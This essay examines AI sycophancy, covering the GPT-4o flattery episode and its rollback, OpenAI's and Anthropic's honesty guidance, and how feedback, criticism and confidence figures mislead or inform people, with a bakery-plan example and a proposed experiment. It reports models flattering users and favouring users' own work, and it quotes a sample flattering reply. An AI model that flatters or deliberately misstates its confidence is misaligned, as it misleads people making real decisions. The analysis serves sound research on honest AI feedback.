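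OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release if the model behaved badly, even if users liked it. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving the problem would mean changing how companies develop and train models.

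The restored version of GPT-4o could still flatter people. Allan Brooks first asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, a week after OpenAI withdrew the update. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It already discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a written rule wasn't enough. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, as guidance organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means models should strengthen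 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a gift they dislike. Claude should "engage critically with speculative ideas rather than giving empty validation", and the company considers it dishonest to placate people with deliberately vague answers. Anthropic also wants a model that "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has".

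Both companies therefore want their models to be honest about uncertainty, but Anthropic's wording explicitly rules out understating confidence as well as overstating it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec much like the old one. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In feedback, for example, a plan with one real strength and a fatal flaw is a harder case than a plan with no strengths.

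OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave models 596 test prompts covering the whole document and had another OpenAI model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Flattery is only one of the 225 topics in the test, so we can learn little about it from these totals. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-5.4 Thinking, usually gave more positive feedback when Naveed and Fain's users claimed to have written the work.

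### Praise

Praise is only informative if it separates strong work from weak. A developer can check this by giving the model plans of known quality and comparing how often it praises the good ones and the bad ones.

When a model praises a piece of work, it should also say what it is comparing the work with. If 20 of every 100 plans for new shops are good, and all 20 are in the better half, a plan in the better half has a 40% chance of being good (20 out of 50). "Better than most" can therefore be true of a plan that will probably fail. "Clearer than most small shops' plans" and "good enough for a bank to lend on" are different verdicts, and the baker needs to know which one she is getting. The model should also have some basis for the comparison, since it may have learned from thousands of business plans without learning which of the shops survived.

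A model's verdict shouldn't depend on who did the work. In one example from the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks the model to score a student's proof. If Mike's proof gets 5 out of 5, the same proof from Maria must get 5 too. The example is about discrimination, but a developer could test whether authorship affects the verdict in the same way, by submitting one plan as the user's own, as a competitor's and with no author named. The advice can still depend on the author's experience, since a first-time business owner may need an explanation of cash flow that an accountant doesn't.

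Compliments about the person are best left out of a verdict, because they may persuade people without being evidence that the idea is good.

A model can still be kind. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were, and that grief reflects how much the person cared. Yet Anthropic also lists selective emphasis among the ways to deceive people. Unlike the grieving owner, the baker still has a decision to make, and she may sign the lease if a chatbot dwells on her excellent suppliers and leaves out the rent.

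### Criticism

People may accept unfair criticism from an AI too easily. The Greek teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it, and the employees in Choi and Chao's experiments considered an AI fairer than a manager when they lost. A model should therefore give reasons that people can check. If it tells the baker "Your rent is more than the shop would earn after wages" instead of "The concept lacks differentiation", she can check the claim against her spreadsheet.

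Giving reasons doesn't always help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with an AI's help, and studies in which explanations made people rely on the AI too much. A reason is probably most useful when the person can check it against something other than the chatbot, such as a lease or a bank statement, so a model should give a couple of reasons like that rather than many vague ones.

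The model should also distinguish fatal problems from minor ones, and state what would change its assessment. Developers who train against flattery need to check that the model doesn't criticise good work, because a model that finds serious fault with everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI adviser should state its disagreement directly, give its reason and move on. The adviser should be readier to disagree when the stakes are high, but should still help if the user goes ahead, because the decision is theirs. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec gives the example of a user who is no longer sure about a partner and asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI treats a plain "yes" as a violation because it makes the decision for the user. A chatbot can tell the baker that her plan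 loses money and still let her decide whether to open the shop.

### Confidence

If a plan depends on five independent claims and a model gives each a 90% chance of being right, it should give only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five are right. A model should therefore state its confidence in each important claim and, separately, in the conclusion. It should also use the same phrase for the same level of confidence, since readers may rely on "pretty confident" much more than on "pretty sure".

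A model should also say what it can't judge. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The baker's forecast of 60 customers a day is a premise of this kind. A chatbot can work out what the shop would earn from 60 customers, but it may have no information about whether they will come. A single confidence figure for "this plan will work" would combine reliable arithmetic with a guess about customer numbers.

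### One reply, before and after

Suppose the baker's plan assumes 60 customers a day, each spending £5, on 26 days a month. Ingredients cost 30% of sales, rent is £3,200 a month and wages are £4,500. She has quotes from two flour mills, but the plan doesn't mention energy bills or business rates, a local property tax. She asks a chatbot whether the plan is any good. A flattering reply might read:

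> This is strong! You've clearly thought hard about your customers, and the corner site is a smart choice. Your rye loaves will set you apart. You'll need to keep an eye on costs, but with your passion and experience I'm confident the second shop will be a success.

A better reply might read:

> On these figures, the shop would lose about £2,240 a month, with sales of £7,800 and costs of £10,040 for ingredients, rent and wages. You would need about 85 customers a day to break even, and more once you add energy and business rates, which the plan leaves out. The section on suppliers is good by a lender's standard because it includes two written quotes. I'm almost certain of the arithmetic, and about 70% sure that £4,500 is too little for the opening hours you list. I can't judge whether 60 customers a day is realistic, because the plan has no count of passers-by and I have no information about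 the street. You would learn more by counting them on two weekdays and a Saturday than I can tell you. If the count suggested well over 85 customers, I'd think much better of the plan.

The second reply's verdict would be the same if a competitor had submitted the plan. It praises one section, against a named standard. The baker can check the main criticism with a calculator, and she knows which number to investigate next. The flattering reply mentions costs, so its author could say it had warned her, but she would be unlikely to read that remark as a reason to delay.

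No experiment has compared these two replies, and the baker might well give the second a lower rating. A developer that trained a model on such ratings could repeat the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o.

### Should a model understate its confidence?

Suppose a well-calibrated chatbot gives the baker's second shop a 70% chance of surviving for two years. Steyvers and colleagues found that people often overestimate how likely a model's answers are to be right, so imagine that she reads "70%" and believes 85%. Should the chatbot write "55%" instead, so that she believes 70%?

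The argument for doing so is that a statement should be judged by the belief it produces. The baker will borrow money because of what she believes, and a correct number on the screen won't help her repay it. Anthropic's rule against deception offers some support, because it covers false impressions created by "technically true statements". If a developer knows that "70%" will leave people believing 85%, the figure is hard to call fully honest.

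One objection is that "55%" misstates the model's view. Anthropic's rule against deception covers attempts to create a false impression, and a model that gives its real estimate isn't trying to create one. Anthropic's rule on calibration also forbids conveying too little confidence. Someone who favours understatement could reply that if the baker hears "55%" and ends up believing 70%, the model has conveyed 70%.

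This reply works better for words than for numbers. "Fairly likely" has no exact meaning, so a developer has to find out how people read it, and choosing a phrase that people take to mean 70% isn't understatement. But a figure like "55%" is exact. Anyone who kept a record would find that 70% of the shops given a "55%" chance survived, and a bank that used the figure in its calculations would get the wrong answer.

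Understatement also harms people who already discount what an AI tells them, as most of the radiologists studied by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did. Suppose the right answer is 70%, and half of users add 15 points to whatever figure the chatbot gives while the other half subtract 15.

| The chatbot writes | Trusting users believe | Sceptical users believe | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | 55% | 15 points |
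| 55% | 70% | 40% | 15 points |

If the two groups are the same size, understatement doesn't reduce the average error, and it leaves the sceptics 30 points too low. If 80% of users were too trusting, writing "55%" would cut the average error from 15 points to 6, but the sceptics would be just as far off. A chatbot could try to adjust the figure to each person's level of trust, but then two partners in the same bakery might get different figures for the same plan.

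A third problem is that trust changes. Users who notice that "55%" forecasts come true 70% of the time may start reading "55%" as 70%. If they then add their usual 15 points, they are back at 85%, and the developer has to write "40%" to get the same result as before. A new user who takes "40%" literally would be badly misled. Defenders can reply that few people check forecasts against outcomes. When nobody told them the answers, the students in Jones and colleagues' study kept relying on a chatbot that was always wrong. But trust can also change because of a news story or a better model, so the developer would have to keep measuring it.

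Understating confidence can also be risky. If the chatbot is 95% sure that the shop will lose money but writes "80%", the baker may take a risk she would otherwise have avoided. Anthropic warns that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and the same applies to unnecessary doubt. A developer could have the chatbot understate its confidence only when the news is good, but then "80%" would mean different things in praise and in criticism.

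I find the objections stronger for numbers. When giving a number, a model should state its real estimate and openly correct the likely misreading, for instance by adding that it has no information about the street. For words, developers should test how people read each phrase. An experiment could test the advice on numbers by giving one group the real figure, another a lowered figure, and a third the real figure with an explanation of its limits, then measuring how far each group's beliefs were from the truth. The results could change my mind, particularly if the explanation didn't help and nearly everyone was too trusting.

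### Warnings and other remedies for users

Open correction may not work. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments where people played doctors and judged whether images of tissue contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong about ten, all with the same 60–40 split between the two kinds of cell. People then classified 25 more images without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified images of the kind the AI got wrong.

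| Experiment | What people read or received | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second (198 people) | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third (243 people) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
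| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, although their "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ reliably. The only two groups that did were the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, late in the part of the experiment with the AI.

The general warning was that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. It reduced errors considerably in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, although the procedure was almost the same. There, people who had the AI's help made about eight times as many errors on these images as people who worked alone, whether or not they had read the warning. Like DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, this suggests that a general warning gives only weak protection.

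In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with an AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. They still followed it on many of the images it got wrong, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The baker may likewise know that chatbots flatter people and still believe one that compliments her. However, classifying cells is very different from hearing a judgment of one's own work, and there was no comparison with a human adviser who gave the same wrong answers.

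Another possible remedy is for people to form their own view before they ask. The judge-advisor experiments all required this, but only so that researchers could measure how much the advice changed people's answers. They had no group that saw the advice first, so they don't show whether an initial answer protects people from bad advice. Answering first might make the baker more likely to notice a disagreement, or it might just make them more stubborn.

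A user who wants to form her own view of a plan before asking a chatbot about it should write that view down and keep it out of the conversation, because telling the chatbot that she likes the plan would probably make its feedback kinder. For the same reason, a chatbot that begins by asking "What do you think of it?" could make flattery worse. A developer could avoid this by having the model write its assessment before asking, keep it hidden while the user answers, and then show it unchanged.

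She could also ask about the plan in a new conversation as if it were somebody else's, which is roughly how Brooks got an honest answer from Gemini. Or she could first test the AI on a plan whose faults she already knows. Vicente and Matute mention studies in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail early on, but add that a bad first impression can also put people off a useful system.

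### A test that a developer could run

A developer could test directly whether people give more weight to a verdict on their own work when it comes from an AI:

1. Each participant writes a short business plan. Specialists who don't know the author rate it, and the researchers class it as strong or weak.
2. The participant rates the plan from 0 to 100 and decides how much of a £5 bonus to bet on its being in the specialists' top half.
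3. An AI drafts two replies of equal length, one favourable and one critical, with no false statements in either. Chance decides which reply the participant gets, and whether it comes with an AI's name or another participant's.
4. The participant rates the plan again and can change the bet. A separate group rereads its plans and gets no reply.

The human label is the hardest part, because nearly half of the learners in Morris and Maes's experiment didn't believe the one they were given. Researchers could make the label true by asking real participants to read the plan and sign a reply only if they agreed with it. They would have to drop any plan with a reply that nobody would sign, which would remove some of the clearest cases.

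The main result would be how much further apart praise and criticism push people's ratings under the AI label:

amplification = (change after AI praise − change after AI criticism) − (change after human praise − change after human criticism)

Suppose praise from an AI raises people's ratings by 10 points and its criticism lowers them by 14, while the same replies from a peer raise them by 6 and lower them by 9. The amplification is then (10 + 14) − (6 + 9) = 9 points. If changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 2,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an amplification of 5 points. That is two and a half times the number in the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the label.

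The changes in ratings after praise and after criticism matter separately as well as in total. If the AI label added weight only to criticism, people might think an AI criticises more fairly than a peer. If ratings of weak plans rose sharply after praise under both labels, the cause would be the wording of the praise, and the developer should reduce the model's flattery before worrying about its reputation.

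Even a large amplification wouldn't show that perceived expertise was the cause, because people might also see an AI as impartial. The developer would need to vary perceived expertise separately, for example by telling some people in the AI groups, before the reply, that the AI had agreed with specialists about 90% of earlier plans, and telling others 60%. Both statements could be true if the developer used two models and chose plans on which both models reached the same verdict, as Yin and colleagues did with their speed-dating predictions.

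If the AI label increases the effect of both praise and criticism, and does so more when people read the 90% figure than the 60% one, then perceived expertise amplifies the AI's verdicts. The harm would appear among people whose weak plans were praised or whose strong plans were criticised. If they also changed their views more after reading the 90% figure, and changed their bets to match, the AI's reputation would be making its mistakes more persuasive.
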